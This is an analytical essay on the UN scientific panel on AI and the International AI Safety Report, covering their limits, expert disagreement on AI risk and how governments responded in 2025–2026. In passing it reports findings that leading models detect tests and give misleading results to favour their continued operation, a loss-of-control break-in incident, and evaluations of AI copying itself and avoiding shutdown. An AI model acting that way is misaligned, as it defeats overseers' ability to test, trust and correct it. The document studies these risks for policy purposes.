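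The drawback is that no government has accepted the passage either. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official views of any government or of the UN. In the example of two states deciding whether to race, the risk estimate changed their behaviour only because both believed it. The UN panel has produced a text that 40 scientists agree on, but each government still has to decide whether to believe it. At the IPCC, governments do part of this in approval sessions before a report comes out. But approval does not commit a government permanently, as the United States showed when it left the IPCC after approving its summaries for decades.

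Governments also weakened the link between the panel's findings and any later agreement. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported that the June 2025 draft cut some of the earlier detail about the panel and specified that its yearly report must not prescribe policy. The third draft included plans for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and the fourth replaced this with a negotiated declaration. In the final text, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives May 2027 as the date of the second Dialogue.

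At the June briefing, the developing countries' bloc asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, and China said it wanted them to be "practical, effective, and actionable". Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it.

### No assessment of military AI

Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to "the non-military domain", so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. The panel also reads the limit as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where this concerns the military. It can therefore assess whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether AI would help an army do so, even though both may need the same knowledge.

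Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty. Bengio told the General Assembly that advanced AI systems now let people without expert skills launch attacks. He said the panel can study this because criminals and terrorists could use the systems. The panel cannot assess how useful the same systems would be to a state at war.

Excluding military AI probably made it easier for rival military powers to accept the panel. Russia's delegate said in June that the work should "pertain purely to the non-military area". But the exclusion removes one of the most important questions for an agreement between such powers. In the two-state example, a larger prize for winning led one state to race even though it fully accepted the risk estimate, and much of that prize may be military. To decide whether to race, a government needs to know both how dangerous the race would be and what military advantage it might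 gain, and the panel's report can cover only the danger.

### Rules of procedure that remain unpublished

The IPCC's member governments decide how it selects authors, reviews drafts and handles conflicts of interest. The governments that created the UN panel could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the UK representative urged them to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). In June the UK asked whether the panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs described parts of it but did not say whether they would publish it.

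The UN panel does not appear to have published its rules of procedure since then. The Safety Report's procedures were public three months before its interim version came out. The UN panel clearly has some rules, since Bengio explained the final sign-off, and Ressa mentioned continuing disclosure of interests and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. But outsiders have to rely on the co-chairs' accounts of how these rules work.

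A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised this secrecy in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but they found that the report had played down the disagreement. They also objected that it does not explain what counts as consensus or how the panel chose its priorities. Ressa had told governments that dissent "stays visible". Members can record a dissent, but this does not show readers which claims the members dropped because they could not agree.

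The panel's funding raises similar doubts. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the public cannot read the declarations. Tucker and colleagues added that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing the declarations would help readers judge how serious such ties are.

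Governments had also tried to keep the panel at some distance from the UN bureaucracy. Oweke recalls that they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN bodies. That office now coordinates it, though staff from other agencies take part. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

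These gaps matter because a government that dislikes a finding can reject the assessment without disputing its evidence, by saying that it cannot know how the panel reached that finding. Publishing the rules would remove this easy and fairly reasonable excuse, though it would not persuade a government determined to object.

### Evidence that developers control

Neither body can require a company to hand over data. This matters because outsiders cannot easily study the most advanced systems themselves. The preliminary report says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The companies that build these models run many of the safety tests and decide which results to release.

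Even honest test results can mislead, because tests saturate. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show which is more capable or how fast they are improving. The panel concludes that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

Models can also detect when they are being tested. The preliminary report says that leading systems are getting better at this and at producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation. A reassuring result may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test. More testing of the same kind will not solve this problem, and a panel that reviews published tests will have the same problem.

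Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of relying heavily on evidence from AI companies and others close to them, even though it warns about companies assessing themselves. One of their examples is the finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This is not the strongest example, because the best-known estimates come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. But even independent evaluators depend on what companies let them see and publish.

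Suppose a company gave an evaluator its internal data on how fast its models were improving, but cut the most informative evidence from the published findings. A panel could cite the evaluator's estimate but could not check most of the evidence behind it. A rival government would have even less reason to trust the estimate, particularly if the company and the evaluator came from the same country.

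The company could have a serious reason for the cuts. Publishing everything might make the assessment more convincing, but the evidence that would best inform governments about the pace of AI research could also help competitors speed it up. Similarly, in Ding's model, a safety warning also reveals progress worth chasing.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent evaluation combined with tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more of the evidence than others. This would probably improve the estimates. But an assessment is most useful to an agreement when every government can examine it on equal terms, and with tiers, governments would also have to negotiate over access. The United States would be unlikely to let Chinese experts see the most sensitive material from US companies, and China would probably be just as protective of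 its own.

Full access would still not produce the shared risk estimate assumed in the earlier example. Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by breaking the accident down into failures of individual parts, as US regulators first did on a large scale in 1975. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system operating in an open-ended environment. After a workshop with 22 experts, they compared two leading methods for modelling the risks and found no consensus on the best method. The panels can describe how a catastrophe might happen and collect signs that it is becoming more likely, but they have no accepted way to turn this into a probability.

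### The evidence dilemma

Even if companies shared everything and researchers agreed on a method, the assessment could still come too late. The preliminary report, citing the Safety Report, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments must either make important decisions about AI before the evidence is good or wait for better evidence and risk being too late to act on it. Bengio told the General Assembly that studies take months or years to carry out and publish, while companies release new systems without waiting for them. He said the panel's report would not contain all the evidence governments wanted, "simply because it doesn't exist yet".

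The dilemma weakens the argument that states should settle the science before they negotiate. If good evidence arrives only once a danger is well advanced, a government that insists on it has in effect decided to wait. Bengio advised governments to accept the uncertainty and weigh the stakes, as risk managers do, even though this sometimes means guarding against dangers that never appear. A panel can describe how bad each outcome might be, but it cannot tell governments whether to worry more about acting too early or too late.

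Shorter, more frequent reports reduce the delay. The brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out about two months after the event, though Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The panel could also work quickly because the incident had already happened and left records to study. If the first clear example of a danger would be a catastrophe, a brief two months later would be of little use.

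## How much of the disagreement about AI risk is scientific

At the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the science is here" and that nobody could claim not to know any longer, according to UN News (2026). In a press release the same day, the United Nations (2026) described governments as making decisions about AI "under great uncertainty". Both statements are fair, because scientists know a good deal about what AI systems can already do and the harm they already cause, but much less about how capable and dangerous later systems will be. An agreement to restrain AI development would depend mostly on what later systems will be like.

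### What both assessments state with confidence

Both assessments conclude that AI is improving quickly but unevenly. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues described systems that could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in an image. Progress has been especially fast in mathematics. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of math problems, some of them at research level, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

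Several harms are also well established. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, and attackers, some linked to states, use it in cyberattacks. The UN panel cites CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known software flaws across 1,507 tasks. The best systems succeeded 83.1% of the time in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

The assessments also agree about the limits of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that no combination of methods makes AI reliable enough for critical uses, and the UN panel found that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. But experts who agree that nobody can guarantee safety may still disagree about how likely a disaster is, because a system whose safety can't be guaranteed may be either very dangerous or safe.

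### Five questions they leave open

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, and others that found fewer young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI. More data should resolve much of this disagreement. In the long run, some economists expect new kinds of work to replace the old, as they have before, while others expect wages and employment to fall sharply if AI can do nearly everything more cheaply than people. Today's labour statistics cannot settle that disagreement because it is about systems that do not exist yet.

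Forecasts for the whole economy are even further apart. The UN panel quotes conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and intermediate ones that it will raise output by 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel also describes a large forecasting exercise in which most of the disagreement was among experts who assumed the same speed of AI progress. They differed over how the economy would absorb the technology, so better evidence about AI itself would not resolve most of their dispute.

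On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report that one AI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. However, knowing what to do is only part of making a weapon. Early trials found little or no difference between people who had AI and people who had only the internet. A later trial found that AI gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Larger trials could narrow the dispute, although security laws and weapons treaties limit what researchers can test and publish.

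Experts disagree most about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different views on what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to act against people's intentions, and how much access people will give them. They judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, but the Hugging Face break-in that summer makes it hard to dismiss the danger as purely theoretical.

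The last open question is whether governance works. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that few have any measure of their real effects. Governments could learn fairly quickly whether a rule reduces fraud, because fraud is common. A rule against rare catastrophes is much harder to judge, since several years would probably pass without one even if the rule had no effect.

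Each of these disputes combines questions of different kinds, as the table shows.

| Subject | More data could settle soon | Only future systems can settle | Partly about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring | Whether people will find work if AI can do nearly every task | How to weigh higher output against lost jobs |
| Productivity | Whether firms that adopt AI produce more | Whether AI will greatly speed up innovation | Who should receive the gains |
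| Biological misuse | How much current AI helps novices in the laboratory | Whether later systems will remove the practical barriers | How much useful research to give up for safety |
| Loss of control | How often current agents evade oversight | Whether people can control far more capable systems | How much risk to accept in return for the benefits |
| Governance | Whether rules reduce common harms | Whether the same rules will work on stronger systems | Whether acting too early is worse than acting too late |

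An assessment body can do most for the first group of questions. The second group is just as factual, but there is little research for a panel to review. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore scientific, but a panel could not resolve it now.

### What surveys of experts show

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of people. Roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). To find out why researchers differ, Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied were mainly academics, with some industry engineers and a small group of AI safety researchers.

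Field found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, and people in the other saw future AI as an agent that may resist control. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only 35% thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

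Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that an intelligent system will tend to seek certain things, such as its own survival, whatever its final goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does.

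Field's own results give two reasons to doubt this. First, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Second, respondents' views barely changed after they read a short text, whether it was a warning about technology or an ordinary news article. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that part of the study. Still, if missing information were the main cause of the disagreement, the warnings should have had some visible effect.

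The survey had a response rate of about 10%, so it may also overrepresent people who care about the subject. It is mainly useful for showing which beliefs people tend to hold together, and is a poor guide to how common each belief is.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger and more recent project, with a panel of more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions, about half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

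Suppose one expert expects AI to raise output by 20% and another expects 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and so a variance of 100. Their central estimates are 10 points either side of 30, so the variance between them is also 100, and the total variance is 200. If a panel persuaded both to adopt 30 as their central estimate, the total would fall to 100. They would then agree completely but still be very unsure. The threshold experiments showed that shared uncertainty can be enough to prevent cooperation.

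In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the probability of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 if progress is slow, but matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work if progress is rapid.

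| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The typical expert thinks rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century about five times as likely. Two people could share that view and still give very different overall estimates because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, a disagreement that time will settle. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one occurred. This part of the disagreement is about politics and has little to do with computer science, and the forecast could change if a panel's warnings made governments act sooner.

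There was more agreement about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

Some disputes about capabilities have already ended sooner than experts expected. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case. Experts in a survey that opened in April 2026 predicted that AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. A model reached about 3.1 hours on 8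 May, before the survey closed.

Opinions about AI's wider effects changed more slowly. The institute asked the same people where AI would probably be in 2040 on a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the groups. New evidence can therefore produce some convergence, at least on how important the technology will be.

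### What happened when the two sides argued it out

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would agree if they listened to each other properly, which surveys cannot show. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and it had 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

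The participants examined each other's arguments at length and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. A crux was useful only if it would be answered by 2030. One example was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither group moved substantially towards the other. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Both groups could understand the opposing arguments and name evidence that would matter to them, but no single answer they expected by 2030 would nearly settle the dispute.

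Much of what remained concerned the longer term. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about severe harm over the next thousand years, including outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The sceptics mainly doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century, and were evidently not confident that it would turn out well.

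The groups also differed over the burden of proof. A sceptic might say predictions of the end of humanity have a poor record, so anyone who makes one needs very strong evidence. A worried expert might answer that building something more capable than people is dangerous unless someone can show it is safe. These are different starting points for interpreting evidence, and neither is simply a mistake about the facts.

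The concerned group's estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. Suppose researchers discover something that is ten times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it is not. If both groups accept this, each should multiply its odds by ten, which raises the concerned group's estimate to about 71% and the sceptics' to about 1.2%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 70, even though they agree about the new evidence. To bring the sceptics to even 10%, the evidence would have to be more than 90 times as likely under catastrophe as otherwise.

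Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed, so their study does not measure how divided experts are in general. It also had only 22 participants, too few to separate the effects of professional background from those of the arguments. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting existential catastrophes. Weeks of careful argument barely changed the estimates of willing participants, so a panel's published report is unlikely to do much better on the same question.

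### Why the dispute could still matter for policy

The science still matters. If the probability of catastrophe is really in dispute by a factor of a hundred or more, two governments with the same values can reasonably choose opposite policies. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk. A government that believed in a 20% chance of catastrophe should be willing to give up to 10% of the value of everything it stood to lose. A government with the same values that believed in a 0.12% chance should give up no more than 0.06%. The first might therefore accept a costly pause in development that the second would sensibly refuse.

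The difference matters most when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the point at which a government would change its policy. In the two-state example, a state whose rival held back would also hold back only if it estimated the risk at 10% or more. Two governments with estimates of 15% and 60% would therefore make the same choice, while two with estimates of 5% and 15% would make opposite choices even though their estimates are closer.

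Mainstream forecasts can also produce this kind of split, because they depend heavily on how fast AI advances. One government might expect slow progress and see little reason for a treaty, while another might expect rapid progress and want one urgently. Both could cite the same experts. If this kind of disagreement is what divides governments, scientific uncertainty may well be what blocks agreement.

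But this argument also weakens the case for relying on a panel. Experts dispute the probability because the decisive evidence does not exist yet, and they start from different assumptions about what to believe until it does. A panel can still help governments notice when an uncertainty is resolved. For instance, it could state in advance which test results would count as signs of rapid progress, as the participants in the adversarial collaboration tried to do with their cruxes.

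### Whether states divide in the same way as experts

If scientific disagreement is what divides states, we would expect experts in China, the United States and Europe to hold different views, or their governments to listen to different experts. None of the surveys described above compares experts by country. In an older survey, conducted in 2016 by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. That question was about timing, and the answers are too old to be good evidence of current opinion.

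Some of the widest disagreements are within a single country. Field quotes two computer scientists at American universities: Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who put it below 1%. Profession also seems to matter. Field asked survey respondents how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57.

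Prominent scientists from rival countries have often agreed in public. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science, lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as co-authors alongside Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing and declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In 2025, the Singapore Consensus listed joint research priorities for AI safety. Researchers are also starting to use a common set of documents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, cites the consensus, both international assessments, and a risk framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the research organisation Concordia AI.

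The two assessment bodies offer similar evidence. The UN panel's members include scientists from China, the United States, Russia and Iran, and none of them recorded a dissent from the preliminary report. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) stressed that the 40 authors came from all five of the UN's regional groups. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report. But many scientists at American institutions helped write it or advised on it, so the absence of a US nominee is weak evidence of what American scientists think.

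This evidence is biased, because scientists who sign joint statements are likely to be those who already agree. Experts from two countries can also agree that loss of control deserves attention while giving it very different probabilities. A proper test would be to ask large samples of Chinese, American and European researchers the same questions in the same month.

Even a close match between governments' positions and experts' views would be hard to interpret. Experts within one country can disagree so widely that a government could find a respected scientist to support almost any policy. If Washington cited the sceptics and Beijing cited the worried experts, each might have been persuaded by its advisers, or might have chosen advisers who supported what it already wanted to do.

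## How governments responded to the assessments

If scientific disagreement prevents states from agreeing, we would expect governments that oppose common rules to question the evidence, and some to change their position when an assessment answers their doubts. They had several chances to do so between August 2025 and December 2026. During that period, the General Assembly created the UN panel and appointed its members, and governments received the second Safety Report, the UN panel's preliminary report and its brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

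### The votes on the UN panel

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. He warned others not to mistake the bloc's "considerable flexibility" in the talks for a retreat from its priorities, which were capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) and a meaningful role in decisions about AI. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

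The United States let the resolution pass. The same day, it cast the only vote against another text, on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, so it was willing to vote alone. Its opposition on AI became open soon afterwards. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue later in 2025 and stated its opposition in the Security Council. Most other countries repeated their earlier positions.

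On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the 40 experts the Secretary-General had proposed for the panel. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. US allies in Europe and Asia supported the appointments, as did Russia and China. The table sorts the reasons delegates gave, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* and Newsday reported them.

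| Kind of reason | Who gave it | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | United States | The panel is a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" |
| Strategic competition | United States | The UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition |
| Distrust of other states | United States | Authoritarian governments might influence international bodies on AI |
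| Distrust of other states | Ukraine | The Russian nominee's links to state institutions could create a conflict of interest |
| Distribution | Group of 77 and China | Developing countries need a fair part in shaping AI governance |
| Distribution | China | The panel should treat capacity-building as a "core issue" |
| Procedure | United States | The UN chose the members in a "non-transparent way" |
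| Procedure | United Kingdom | The panel should publish its working methods |

None of these reasons concerns what AI can do or how dangerous it is, but the panel had not yet published anything that a government could dispute. A government might have voted no because it thought the UN was the wrong place to deal with AI, even if it was convinced that AI was dangerous, and another that thought the dangers exaggerated might have voted yes in the hope of getting help with its own AI industry. Ukraine supported creating the panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but abstained because of one of the 40 nominees, so almost nothing about its view of AI can be inferred from its vote.

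The vote shows that the United States turned against the panel before the panel had published any findings, so the findings cannot have caused that shift.

Governments may also have had reasons they did not give. Complaining about a secretive selection process sounds better than refusing any constraint, and a call for capacity-building can be partly a request for money. But a government that doubted the dangers of AI had little need to hide it, because scientific doubt is a respectable objection. President Bush cited it when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol. The US delegate could have raised similar doubts about AI in February, but instead talked about sovereignty and competition.

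### The Safety Report loses a backer

The second Safety Report came out in early February 2026, shortly before the vote. Its backers included the United Kingdom, China and the European Union. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed at the time.

Backing the report would have committed the United States to very little. Bengio and colleagues state that government-nominated advisers gave only technical feedback and that the report endorses no particular policy. The refusal is more simply explained by Trump's wider withdrawal from international bodies than by a rejection of the findings. A few weeks earlier, he had ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC and many other such bodies. The first edition had also appeared within days of his inauguration, so the decision to back it probably came from the Biden administration.

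The second edition found stronger evidence for several risks than the first did, but received less support from the country with the most advanced AI companies. If better evidence were the main influence on a government's position, we would expect that support to have increased.

Later that month, governments met in Delhi for the AI Impact Summit. The series had begun at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit and continued in Paris in 2025 as the AI Action Summit. The word "safety" was dropped from the title while the evidence of risk was growing, though this is a weak sign of what other governments think, because the host picks the name.

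The two leading AI powers were reluctant to endorse even non-binding texts. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration, and in early February 2026 both it and China declined to endorse principles on military AI at a summit in Spain. Pandey (2026), in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, reported that only 35 of the 85 countries taking part endorsed them. The UN panel is not allowed to study military AI, so it can't supply the facts for another attempt.

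The Safety Report seems to have had more influence on laws within countries. In a private discussion of AI policy in July, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law, and that officials there are starting to track risks under those headings. California's law SB 53, which includes public reporting on AI risks, also draws on the report. The discussion was anonymous, so readers cannot check who made the claim about China or what it was based on. If it is correct, Chinese and Californian regulators now classify some of the same dangers in similar ways without any agreement between their governments. That would make it easier to compare incidents if the two countries ever decided to share them.

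The participants disagreed about what would persuade Chinese policymakers to take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought it would take evidence of artificial general intelligence. Others thought the release of more capable models and recent American actions had already begun to change the policymakers' position, which would mean that events influence them at least as much as reports do.

### Geneva and Shanghai

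The UN panel's preliminary report came out five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Ressa said at the launch that the report's neutrality on policy made it "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations transcript. Bengio recalled that when the co-chairs met member states in June, many of the questions were about sovereignty, the concentration of power, and the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't.

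Governments had expressed similar priorities before the report appeared. Tanner and colleagues write that six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments could choose this ranking without thinking AI was safe, because a country with no advanced AI companies can do little about the most powerful systems but can use help with training and equipment. A more precise estimate of the danger would not provide the help these governments ranked first.

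All 193 UN members took part in the Dialogue. The European Union called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States, which had skipped the launch the year before, sent a White House adviser who repeated its earlier message about adopting AI, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty.

Some participants in the July discussion thought the panel's report had extended the UN's debate beyond capacity-building to safety and security. That would matter because governments can't negotiate over a subject until it is on the agenda. Others found the Geneva debate abstract. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported calls for adaptive rules, a smaller digital divide and a move from abstract ethics to concrete measures. The meeting had no mandate to negotiate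 a treaty, so the lack of one does not count against the panel.

Ten days after the Dialogue, China hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization in July 2025, a month before the UN created its panel. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the organization as more about appearances than commitments.

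The United States was building its own group. At a Washington summit in late June, it signed a joint statement with 34 other countries in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The summit was part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths begun in December 2025. The administration was therefore willing to sign international statements on AI with partners it had chosen, which fits its objection in February to a body that authoritarian governments might influence.

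Both groups began before the UN panel published anything. They offered members technology, investment and a powerful partner, and a country could join either one without taking a view on loss of control. If different views of the danger were what divided states, we might instead expect governments with similar risk estimates to join together.

### Reactions to the September brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It also said that incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which already protect people in aviation and medicine, might not be enough for more capable agents.

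The next day, Guterres called for "responsible pacing of AI" and more safeguards in his farewell address to the General Assembly. Less than an hour later, Trump told the same audience that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that Trump also mocked people who say "AI is going to kill us all", comparing them to those who had warned about climate change. According to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026), he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" earlier that month.

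This is the closest any major government came to disputing the science. But Trump did not mention the brief or offer evidence against it, and he attacked a prediction of severe loss of control that the brief did not make. His account of climate science was also wrong. Borenstein pointed out that the 2018 UN report Trump seemed to have in mind never said that everyone would die.

If Trump sincerely believes that the danger is a hoax, then the United States and, say, France disagree about the facts, and this may affect what they will sign. But a panel probably could not resolve the disagreement, because he dismisses the people giving the warnings as well as the warnings. He also said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. As with climate change, a leader may doubt a danger because he dislikes the remedy, and the speech does not show whether Trump's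 doubt or his objection to the remedy came first.

His administration's conduct suggests that it takes some of the risks seriously. An executive order in June set up a classified process to designate the most advanced AI models and asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Officials would have little reason to issue such an order if they saw no danger in advanced AI. The administration also held back two of Anthropic's models for a time, although its quarrel with the company makes its motive hard to judge. It seems to object more to letting other countries decide how to respond to the risks than to the claim that the risks exist.

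On 23 September the Security Council met to discuss AI at France's request. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the meeting. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("Security Council discusses AI development and responses to safety risks"), wrote that all four warned of risks from AI's rapid development. The governments present drew different conclusions. The table compares what they said there, or earlier that week, with their positions before the panel published anything.

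| Government | Before July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The UN has no business governing AI | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and international control is unacceptable |
| China | The panel should make capacity-building a priority | Development and safety deserve equal weight |
| Russia | The panel should keep to non-military AI | People must control AI, but each state should decide how |
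| United Kingdom | The panel needs trust and open procedures | Countries need regulation to gain AI's full benefits |
| European Union, France | The panel must be independent | States should write common rules through the UN |

No government in the table visibly reversed its position. The United States and Russia both accepted part of the scientific case, and their disagreements were about policy rather than how the technology behaves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that AI was advancing rapidly but denied that this justified a pause. Russia's delegate put human control of AI first but wanted each state to set the controls.

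China's record is harder to explain as a scientific dispute. It voted to appoint the UN panel and backed the Safety Report, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that it called for "shared global governance". Yet when the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures shortly before the General Assembly, neither China nor the United States supported them. China may have objected to who wrote the appeal, or it may privately consider the danger smaller than the Europeans do. Either way, supporting both assessments was not enough to make it support binding rules.

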